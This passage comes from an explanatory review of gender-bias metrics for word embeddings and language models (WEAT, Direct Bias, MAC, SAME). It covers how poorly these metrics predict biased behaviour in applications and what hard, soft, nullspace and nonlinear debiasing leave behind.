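Most words and gender pairs gave consistent scores across random seeds, with an intraclass correlation above 0.6 (1 would be perfect consistency). Agreement between the three scoring rules was low for most words, even though the rules' scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with each other. Both results can hold because the agreement figure compares how the rules score a single word across the 23 pairs, while the correlations probably compare the words' averages. The rules can put occupations in much the same order and still differ on which pair makes "nurse" look most female. The correlations matter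 more for a researcher who averages over many pairs.

They also examined six of WEAT's word lists, including maths, arts and career, and found that the eight words on each list mostly behaved consistently. They measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which treats the words as items in a questionnaire and the gender pairs as the people answering it. Alpha is high when a pair that makes "algebra" look more male tends to do the same to "geometry". This does not show that both words lean towards men, and a quirk in a pair that shifts every word in the same direction would also raise alpha.

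A repeatable score can still be wrong. Valentini and colleagues trained embeddings on shuffled text, which has no real word associations, yet frequent words leaned male across five shuffles.

### WEAT and the fairness of applications

Much debiasing research assumes that a less biased embedding leads to a fairer application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no earlier work confirming this when they wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that human-like associations exist in embeddings, and later researchers turned it into a predictor of harm "via a somewhat muddy logical journey".

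Goldfarb-Tarrant's team looked at two applications, coreference resolution and hate speech detection on Twitter. In coreference resolution, a program works out which noun a pronoun refers to. Given "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased program may fail to link "she" to the farmer but succeed when the pronoun is "he". In hate speech detection, a false alarm censors a harmless message, and a miss lets abuse through.

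They measured an application's bias as the gap between groups in precision (the share of its positive decisions that are correct) or in recall (the share of true cases it finds). For the English hate-speech test, they labelled ten thousand tweets by hand as aimed at men, women or neither.

Measuring a correlation requires embeddings with different amounts of bias, so the researchers both reduced and increased it. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, taking out sentences that matched stereotypes to reduce bias, or sentences that contradicted them to increase it. The other adjusted finished embeddings by moving some words closer together and others further apart. For example, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" reduces bias. After each change, the researchers recalculated WEAT's effect size, retrained the application on the new vectors and measured its gap.

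The comparisons covered these tasks:

| Task | Bias studied | WEAT tests |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference | Gender | Career and family, maths and arts, science and arts |
| English hate speech | Gender | The same three |
| Spanish hate speech | Gender | One new test |
| Spanish hate speech | Migrants | One new test |

There were eight pairings of a task with a WEAT test. Two kinds of embedding (word2vec and fastText) and two kinds of gap brought the total to 32 combinations, covering hundreds of trained models. In a few combinations, WEAT and the gap had a moderately high correlation. Most had no correlation or a negative one, in which the application became less fair as WEAT fell.

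The paper's title overstates this result, since WEAT did track behaviour in some conditions. But someone who uses WEAT to choose an embedding won't know in advance whether it will do so in their case. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise testing the application itself.

The experiment tests only WEAT's effect size. Shrinking every word's leaning tenfold would change Direct Bias but not WEAT's effect size, so an application could become fairer while the effect size stayed the same. Schröder and colleagues ask whether the failures blamed on cosine scores come from flaws in particular scores or from using geometry as a sign of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant's results can't settle this because they include neither Direct Bias nor MAC.

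### Matching the words to the task

The English WEAT lists contain words for careers, families, maths, science and the arts, but the coreference test uses occupations such as nurse and farmer, so an embedding can change on one set of words and not on the other. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with word lists taken from the application tests. WEAT then had a moderate to high correlation with bias in coreference, but little or none with bias in hate-speech detection.

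The difference between the tasks makes sense. A coreference program has to determine whether "she" refers to the farmer, and the closeness of "she" and "farmer" in the embedding is directly relevant. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on many other words, so bias in a few gendered ones may have little effect.

Even for coreference, the researchers warn against replacing the application test with WEAT, because WEAT might underestimate the bias. WEAT is also less useful if it works only with words taken from the test it would replace.

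*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) gives a second reason to think that the choice of data matters. Orgad and colleagues had found that a different score, computed from a model's internal representations, correlated strongly with several measures of behaviour when both were calculated on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* repeated the comparison with the score calculated on another dataset, r² was 0.025, which is practically no correlation. This shows how much a reported correlation can depend on shared data, although the comparison didn't test WEAT, Direct Bias or MAC.

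### Other causes of unfair behaviour

*The SAME score* offers a different reply to Goldfarb-Tarrant. Unfair behaviour can come from the data used to train the application as well as from bias in the vectors. If a set of biographies contains few male nurses, a classifier may learn to miss them even when "nurse" is neutral in the embedding. We should therefore expect weak correlations, and a moderate one is evidence that the embedding contributes to the unfair behaviour.

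This reply is convincing for comparisons between unrelated models, but it explains less of Goldfarb-Tarrant's result. Each of their comparisons changed only the embedding and kept the same task, training data and type of program. A bias from the task's data that adds the same amount every time shifts all the gaps equally and leaves the correlation unchanged. The other causes could hide a real relationship only if they interact with the embedding, or if chance differences between training runs are large compared with the embedding's effect.

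The reply also makes the scores harder to refute, since people can use it to excuse almost any weak result. Stating in advance how large a correlation to expect would help.

### Sixty-six classifiers and 26 language models

A 2024 version of *The SAME score* compares SAME, a score based on mean differences between groups, with WEAT and Direct Bias. The researchers took 22 pretrained language models and trained a small classifier on the embeddings from each, without altering the models. For more variety, they also made two debiased versions of each model's embeddings, using hard debiasing to remove one or three principal components, which gave them 66 classifiers for each task.

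In one task, the classifier predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The researchers measured its bias as the difference in true positive rates between genders. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses the classifier labels correctly minus the share of male nurses it labels correctly. In the other task, the classifier decides whether online comments that mention a gender, race or religion are toxic.

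A separate test used CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs, to measure bias in 26 models that predict hidden words. One sentence in each pair fits a stereotype about a group, and the other names a different group instead. A model's bias is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotypical sentence.

The researchers then picked the models whose behaviour was more than one standard deviation from the average and compared them in pairs. The table shows how often each score correctly identified the more biased model. Guessing would be right half the time. gWEAT replaces WEAT where there are more than two groups.

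| Test | SAME | WEAT or gWEAT | Direct Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Toxic comments, race | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Toxic comments, religion | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Toxic comments, gender | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 0.75 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

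SAME has the best average rank, 1.4, against 2.1 for Direct Bias and 2.3 for WEAT. Its lead is less clear in the accuracies themselves, which average 0.59 over all eight tests, against 0.55 for WEAT and 0.48 for Direct Bias. SAME's advantage comes entirely from the four classification tests, where it averages about 0.69. On CrowS-Pairs it averages 0.49, no better than guessing, and its rankings for race and gender are wrong more than 80% of the time.

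The researchers suggest that SAME and Direct Bias fail on gender because they don't account for the direction of a bias, though they call this explanation speculative. A model that strongly associates women with football would score high on both measures, even though the association goes against the stereotype and the model would look unbiased on CrowS-Pairs. WEAT does account for direction, and it ranked every pair correctly for gender but wrongly for age. Across all 26 models, WEAT scores had no significant correlation with behaviour.

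The extreme values are probably due to the small number of comparisons. The gender and religion accuracies for CrowS-Pairs are all multiples of one sixth, so each may rest on as few as six comparisons. Those for age are multiples of one quarter, so they may rest on as few as four. If the six came from comparing each of two models with each of three others, a score that ordered the five models at random would get all six right one time in ten, and all six wrong just as often.

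Direct Bias performed barely better than chance in most of the classification tests. The test design may have put it at a disadvantage, because two thirds of the classifiers used embeddings altered by hard debiasing, which removes the components that Direct Bias measures.

The results for single occupations are more encouraging. For each occupation, the researchers deleted names and pronouns from the biographies, averaged the biographies' gender leaning, and compared this average with the classifier's difference in true positive rates. For most models, the WEAT and SAME scores correlated with these differences: occupations whose biographies leaned female tended to have a higher true positive rate for women. The correlations for Direct Bias were scattered around zero, possibly because Direct Bias, unlike the differences, has no sign.

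Results for individual sentences were weaker. For religion in CrowS-Pairs, a sentence pair's SAME score correlated significantly with the model's preference in some models, at about 0.3 to 0.4, but most sentence-level comparisons were not significant. Scores for whole models also rarely correlated with behaviour, except for religion in CrowS-Pairs, where both SAME and Direct Bias did. The signed score for a single occupation was therefore more informative about behaviour than an average over all occupations.

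They also checked how much the scores depend on the choice of text. Replacing bare job titles with half of the biographies changed SAME by 0.05 on average, and WEAT and Direct Bias by 0.11 each, with WEAT rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A change of 0.11 is larger than the Direct Bias of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported for occupations in Google News, so a score for single words may be a poor estimate of the score for the same words in sentences.

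SAME's developers ran this study themselves. They published the cases in which their score failed, which makes the results more credible, but they also chose the word lists, the models and the comparisons. A replication by another group would be stronger evidence that SAME is better than WEAT or Direct Bias.

### Audits of current models

Three studies from 2026 cover newer models, but none uses Direct Bias or MAC, so the 2024 study is still the more relevant evidence on how Direct Bias relates to behaviour.

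Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited six multilingual embedding models of the kind used to match candidates with jobs. The audit used 99,000 biographies from 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav averaged the cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's, and treated a higher average as less bias. Knowledge distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another's output, lowered the score of one model, E5-Base, from 0.776 to 0.599. Fine-tuning E5-Base to separate relevant from irrelevant documents made no significant difference.

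Like MAC, this score measures closeness without comparing it with anything else. It equals the inner product of the average male vector and the average female vector, so any component that all the biographies share raises it. In particular, it has no same-gender baseline. If distillation spreads all the biographies further apart, men's biographies will be less similar both to women's and to other men's.

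Yadav's own check supports this concern. When Yadav subtracted the overall mean from the vectors or removed their largest components, the effect of distillation was unstable and sometimes changed direction. Yadav therefore also uses a second test, which measures whether a sentence is closer to a stereotypical continuation than to one that contradicts the stereotype. After distillation, E5-Base's preference for stereotypes rose from 0.002 to 0.013 for professions and from −0.002 to 0.013 for gender, but fell from 0.009 to about zero for race. Yadav tested whether each value differed from zero, not whether it had changed, so these results only weakly support a general increase in bias.

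The audit is more useful as a warning about statistics. An earlier version of the analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent observations, although each biography appeared in thousands of them. That version gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference of 0.0046. Yadav corrected this by comparing the 28 professions instead. The audit doesn't measure behaviour, such as which candidates a search would rank first, so it can't show whether the score predicts discrimination.

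*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* tested behaviour by asking six chat models to act as recruiters and rate, from 1 to 10, how well job postings suited candidates who differed only in gender. Women averaged 6.72 for the assertive, "agentic" postings and 7.53 for the caring, "communal" ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that wasn't significant. On WEAT, agentic postings were closer to male terms than communal ones were, with effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45.

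The two results agree in direction, but WEAT didn't match the ratings when the researchers tested job titles and descriptions separately. With only the titles, the chat models showed no significant difference between the two styles for either gender. With only the descriptions, women's ratings differed by 0.69 between the styles. Yet in one of the two embedding models, WEAT was larger for titles (1.42) than for descriptions (1.01). The effect on women also disappeared when the chat models played job seekers rating their own interest. The postings and their WEAT values were unchanged, so no score computed from the postings alone could have predicted both outcomes.

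The researchers calculated WEAT on two separate embedding models, not on the chat models that produced the ratings, so they describe the result as indirect evidence. It shows that the association between job language and gender is common to several models, but not that this association caused the ratings.

Jeliński and colleagues found the closest match with behaviour by measuring how one model changes instead of comparing different models. They fine-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on harmless and on harmful data, then blended the two in steps to get seven versions of each. For each version, they measured how far sentences about a social group had moved towards negative sentences and away from positive ones, compared with the original model. This resembles a change in WEAT's per-word score, although they computed it from each sentence's list of cosines with fixed sentences.

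They compared these shifts with changes in three kinds of behaviour: harmful responses, agreement with stereotypes and toxic continuations of a text. The shifts correlated with behaviour in 15 of 18 settings. The strongest correlation, for Llama's agreement with stereotypes, had a magnitude of 0.84. The correlations were weaker when fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and the one for Gemma's harmful responses was then near zero (−0.04).

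This method beat the sentence version of WEAT, a plain cosine score, on the two benchmarks for harmful responses and agreement with stereotypes. It takes about three minutes per model, so it could serve as a quick check before slower tests of behaviour.

These results conflict with the view of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that a correlation missing in simple word embeddings was unlikely to appear in more complex models. Jeliński and colleagues reply that word embeddings are fixed vectors detached from any particular model, whereas their own study measures the vectors a model computes as it processes text. That is a plausible reason for the difference, but their design also makes a correlation easier to find. The same harmful data changed both the vectors and the behaviour, in steps from mild to severe, and each version contributed several groups to the correlation. A harder test would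 be whether the method detects a smaller bias that arises by accident during fine-tuning on ordinary data.

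## What the scores show after debiasing

Researchers often use bias scores to check whether a debiasing method has worked. This check is circular when Direct Bias is used to evaluate hard debiasing, because hard debiasing removes exactly the component that Direct Bias measures. Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced both in the same paper.

### Neutralise and equalise

Hard debiasing starts from the bias subspace B, which comes from the defining sets. It then treats neutral words and group words differently.

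Neutralising applies to the neutral words. It subtracts from each word vector w its projection onto the subspace, w_B, and rescales what is left to length 1:

w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

Equalising applies to sets of group words that should differ only in the group they mark, such as {grandmother, grandfather}. Let μ be the average of the set, μ_B the projection of that average onto B, and ν = μ − μ_B. Each word e in the set becomes

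e′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (e_B − μ_B) / ‖e_B − μ_B‖

Every word in the set now has the same part ν outside the subspace. With a single bias direction, the two words of a pair are at equal distances on either side of zero along it. The square root gives each new vector a length of 1.

Subtracting μ_B matters for pairs such as male–female, where both words fall on the female side of the gender direction. Without this step, rescaling would give "male" and "female" the same vector.

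After both steps, "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather", but it can still be closer to both of them than to "gal" and "guy". But equalising also removes harmless differences, such as the legal sense of "grandfather" in "to grandfather a regulation".

### A zero that follows from the algebra

A neutralised word has no component along the gender direction g, so its cosine with g is zero. Direct Bias is therefore zero for any list of neutralised words and any exponent c above zero. This would be true even if g were a random direction unrelated to gender. The zero confirms that the program did the subtraction correctly, but is no evidence that the embedding is fair.

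Recomputing the bias direction from the new vectors doesn't make the test independent of the debiasing. If debiasing also equalised the defining pairs, the difference between the two vectors in each pair is an exact multiple of the original bias direction g. PCA therefore returns g again, with 100% of the variance, and Direct Bias is still zero.

WEAT's effect size is undefined if its group words come from equalised pairs and the words it scores have been neutralised. Bolukbasi and colleagues prove that a neutralised word is equally close to both words of an equalised pair, so every per-word score is zero and the effect size is 0/0.

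A test is more informative when it uses group words that were not used in the debiasing. Suppose g and another gender direction h have a cosine of 0.5, the average among Bolukbasi's ten pairs, and a word has a cosine of 0.3 with both. After neutralising, the word's cosine with g is 0, but its cosine with h is still 0.157, about half its original value.

Bolukbasi and colleagues instead tested their method by generating 150 she–he analogies from the Google News embedding and asking crowd workers to judge them. A majority of workers considered 19% of the analogies stereotypical before hard debiasing and 6% afterwards. Scores on two word-similarity benchmarks and one analogy benchmark barely changed, which suggests that the vectors remained useful.

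Part of the drop in stereotypical analogies follows from the algebra. The program ranked word pairs by the cosine between their difference and she − he. The difference between two neutralised words is at right angles to g, so once "she" and "he" are equalised, a pair such as nurse–surgeon scores zero and drops out of the ranking.

### Direct Bias and MAC in opposite directions

Take he = (0.6, 0.8, 0), she = (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and a neutral word w = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). All three have length 1, and the bias direction is g = (1, 0, 0). Neutralising removes the first coordinate of w, which leaves (0, 0.48, 0.64). This has length 0.8, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). Equalising doesn't change "he" and "she", because they already differ only in the sign of their first coordinate.

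| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with "he" | 0.744 | 0.48 |
| Cosine with "she" | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Direct Bias | 0.6 | 0 |
| MAC | 0.616 | 0.52 |

Direct Bias falls from 0.6 to 0, but MAC moves further from 1, which Manzini and colleagues would interpret as an increase in bias. The word no longer leans towards "he", but rescaling has enlarged the component it shares with both group words.

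With one pair of group words, if m is a word's average cosine with the pair and x is its cosine with the bias direction g, neutralising the word changes m to m/√(1 − x²). This moves m further from zero unless m or x is already zero. The change is tiny for ordinary words. With x = 0.08, the average for occupations in Google News, m grows by only 0.3%.

Several pairs can behave differently, because the average of all the group words may itself have a component t along g. The average cosine then becomes

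m′ = (m − tx) / √(1 − x²)

Suppose m = 0.384, t = 0.2 and x = 0.4. Then m′ is 0.332, and MAC rises from 0.616 to 0.668. For a word that leans equally far the other way, with x = −0.4, MAC falls to 0.494. Both words have lost the same amount of bias, but by MAC the first has improved and the second has got worse. This asymmetry may explain some of the rise in MAC that Manzini and colleagues found for gender.

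### Gender among the neighbours

Neutralising removes a word's component along g but hardly changes its similarity to other neutral words. If two words each have a cosine of 0.08 with g, their inner product falls by only 0.006 before rescaling. Words that were close because they appear in similar contexts therefore mostly stay close.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined gender in the hard-debiased Google News vectors and in GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to confine gender to one coordinate. They excluded words on the published lists of gendered words and labelled the rest male or female by their original projection on he − she.

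They then ran three kinds of test. In the first, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without using the labels. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the labels of 4,000 others. In the third, they correlated each word's original lean with the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male. Guessing would score about 50% on the first two.

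| Test | Google News | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Debiasing lowered every score, but the embeddings still contained most of the information about the original bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

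Gonen and Goldberg also ran three of WEAT's gender tests on the debiased vectors. They used first names as the group words because the debiasing methods already handle words such as "girl" and "brother". For the hard-debiased vectors, the p-values were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for maths and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts. A researcher who used equalised words instead would have found no association in the same embedding. Gonen and Goldberg give no effect sizes, so their results show that associations remained but not how much they shrank.

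"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argues that the gender patterns left after debiasing matter more than a word's closeness to "he" or "she". A program that screens job applications might never see an applicant's gender, but it could learn from past decisions to prefer words that mostly appear in men's résumés. This is easier to learn when the embedding places those words close together.

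*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) reports Direct Bias alongside the same kinds of test, which makes the contrast explicit. In the clustering column, a score of 0 means the clusters carry no information about the labels, and 1 means they match the labels perfectly.

| Vectors | Direct Bias | Clustering | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.052 | 0.933 | 0.992 |
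| word2vec, hard-debiased | 0.000 | 0.440 | 0.887 |
| GloVe | 0.055 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | 0.000 | 0.302 | 0.927 |

The classifier in this table is a logistic regression, which can only learn linear boundaries, so gender was still easy to recover from the vectors along directions other than g.

Dawkins also measured bias in the behaviour of a program trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Given "A person prepared a meal", the program should be equally undecided about "A man prepared a meal" and "A woman prepared a meal", but it tended to infer that the person was a man. Hard debiasing reduced the average error by about a fifth, from 0.206 to 0.163 with word2vec and from 0.198 to 0.155 with GloVe, while Direct Bias fell to zero. Across the embeddings in the study, the correlation between Direct Bias and this error was only 0.104. The comparison is slightly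 unfair to hard debiasing, which deliberately keeps the vectors for "man" and "woman" different.

The clustering result also holds in Dutch. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) repeated the test on three sets of vectors. After debiasing, accuracy stayed at 1.0 for one and 0.999 for another. It fell from 0.611 to 0.605 for the third, a FastText embedding, but its clusters matched gender poorly even before debiasing, so there was little to remove.

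### Is the remaining pattern bias?

Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that an embedding can be unbiased only with respect to particular word pairs. Removing the difference between "man" and "woman" may not remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman", because the two differences may point in different directions. They suggest that this may be why words still cluster by gender after debiasing with a handful of pairs.

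"Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations" proves that removing a bias subspace can be equivalent to training on text that is unbiased with respect to the chosen word pairs. The proof requires an embedding that reproduces the text's statistics perfectly, vectors left at their original lengths, and a subspace that contains the difference between the vectors in every pair. Hard debiasing normally scales the vectors to length 1 and removes only the first principal component, so the guarantee doesn't cover the vectors that Gonen and Goldberg tested.

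In their 2022 preprint, Schröder and colleagues add that the clusters may reflect something other than gender. Types of occupation, for example, might differ in many ways and happen to line up with gender stereotypes. Because nobody has ruled this out, they don't accept the clustering result as evidence against cosine-based scores.

The words in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment make this plausible. The male list includes "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery", while the female list includes "bra", "breastfeeding", "sew" and "diets". An algorithm could separate many of these by distinguishing sport from clothing and motherhood. A useful control would be to remove a direction unrelated to gender and see whether the words at its two ends also stay in separate clusters. Gonen and Goldberg report no such control.

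Even if both replies are right that the scores measure what they are defined to measure, a Direct Bias of zero is not good evidence of fairness. A hiring program that relies on sports vocabulary can disadvantage women whether those words cluster because of gender or because they are about sport.

### Hard and soft debiasing under four scores

Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023), in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, compared hard debiasing with soft debiasing, which removes the gender component only partly. They applied both to word2vec, FastText and GloVe vectors and scored the results in four ways, none of which was Direct Bias or MAC:

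- WEAT's effect size, for seven pairs of word lists.
- Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), which trains a classifier to recognise negative words and measures how unevenly it predicts negativity across a set of other words. Lower is better.
- The Embedding Coherence Test (ECT), which ranks a list of words by closeness to the average male vector and again by closeness to the average female vector, then correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means the order is the same.
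- An analogy test, in which the embedding has to match he–she with one of four pairs. One pair differs in gender by definition, one is a stereotype such as doctor–nurse, and two are unrelated to gender.

Their published values allow a direct count of which method came out ahead:

| Score | Hard better | Soft better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, closer to 0 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| RNSB, lower | 13 | 8 | 0 |
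| ECT, higher | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Analogy test, fewer stereotyped answers | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Hard debiasing does clearly better than soft debiasing on WEAT and ECT, and less clearly so on RNSB. On the analogy test, soft debiasing does better for all three embeddings. In word2vec, for example, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 13.4% to 11.6% after hard debiasing and to 10.2% after soft debiasing.

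A debiasing method can also reduce bias by one score and increase it by another. For the career and family words in word2vec, hard debiasing lowered WEAT from 0.35 to 0.03 but raised RNSB from 0.0059 to 0.0065. In FastText, it lowered WEAT from 0.38 to 0.03 but raised RNSB from 0.0026 to 0.0031.

Hard debiasing left WEAT between 0.74 and 0.82 for lists of male and female roles, far higher than for the other lists, probably because some role words are gendered by definition and the method does not change them. Fersini and colleagues note that "maid", "waitress" and "housewife" still leaned female, and they regard the lack of male equivalents as a warning sign.

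They also conclude from the analogy test that the debiased vectors may still be biased, because correct answers became less common. In word2vec, hard debiasing reduced the share of correct answers from 82.6% to 79.5%, but it also reduced the share of stereotyped answers and raised the share unrelated to gender from 3.9% to 8.9%. The embedding had become worse at capturing legitimate gender differences, which is a drawback of debiasing but not a sign of stereotypes.

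### Removing more components

Kresin and colleagues asked whether removing more of the gender subspace would help. They removed principal components of the gender pairs from GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings, both the first k together, for increasing k, and each one alone. After each removal they measured Direct Bias, WEAT, how far the vectors moved and how many of each word's nearest neighbours stayed the same.

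In all three embeddings, removing the first component cut Direct Bias almost to zero, and it stayed there as more were removed. Removing any later component alone barely changed it. WEAT responded more slowly and sometimes rose as more components were removed, while the vectors moved further from their original positions and words kept fewer of their old neighbours. The bias results appear only as rescaled curves, so the study doesn't show how large the remaining WEAT associations were.

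Kresin and colleagues take the collapse of Direct Bias as strong evidence that direct bias lies mostly in one dimension. If the direction they measured was the first component, the collapse was inevitable. Later components are at right angles to the first, so removing them cannot change a word's projection onto it. The share of variance explained by the first component is better evidence, but it was only about half.

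WEAT responds unevenly because it can add positive and negative terms. Kresin and colleagues used the difference between the two lists' associations, without dividing by a standard deviation. As shown earlier, this difference is an inner product, so it is a sum with one term for each direction. Suppose the terms for three components are 0.06, −0.02 and 0.03, and everything else adds up to zero. As the components are removed in order, WEAT falls from 0.07 to 0.01, rises to 0.03 and then falls to 0 (ignoring the small effect of rescaling). A rise in WEAT therefore need not mean that debiasing has introduced a new bias, since it may have removed an association that was offsetting another.

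### Removing what a classifier can recover

A stricter goal is to make gender impossible to predict from the vectors. One method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to detect gender, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until new classifiers do poorly. In Dawkins's tests on GloVe, it reduced the accuracy of logistic regression to 0.660 and the clustering score to 0.015, far below the results for hard debiasing. But it also removed much of the legitimate distinction between words such as "king" and "queen", and the share of gender analogies the embedding got right fell from 80% to 20%.

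Removing linear directions leaves patterns that a more flexible classifier can use. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier non-linear methods also left gender partly recoverable from the vectors of short biographies. Their method reduces a measure of statistical dependence that can detect both linear and non-linear relationships.

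Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that removal is complete under two conditions. The new vectors must be statistically independent of gender, so that no classifier can recover it, and the original vectors must be exactly recoverable from the new ones plus the gender label, so that no other information is lost. Training on real data only approximates these conditions, so the proof doesn't certify any particular set of vectors.

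The proof also assumes that the rest of the information is independent of gender, which Simai and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. If sports vocabulary is a clue to gender, a method has to either lose some information about sport or leave some about gender.
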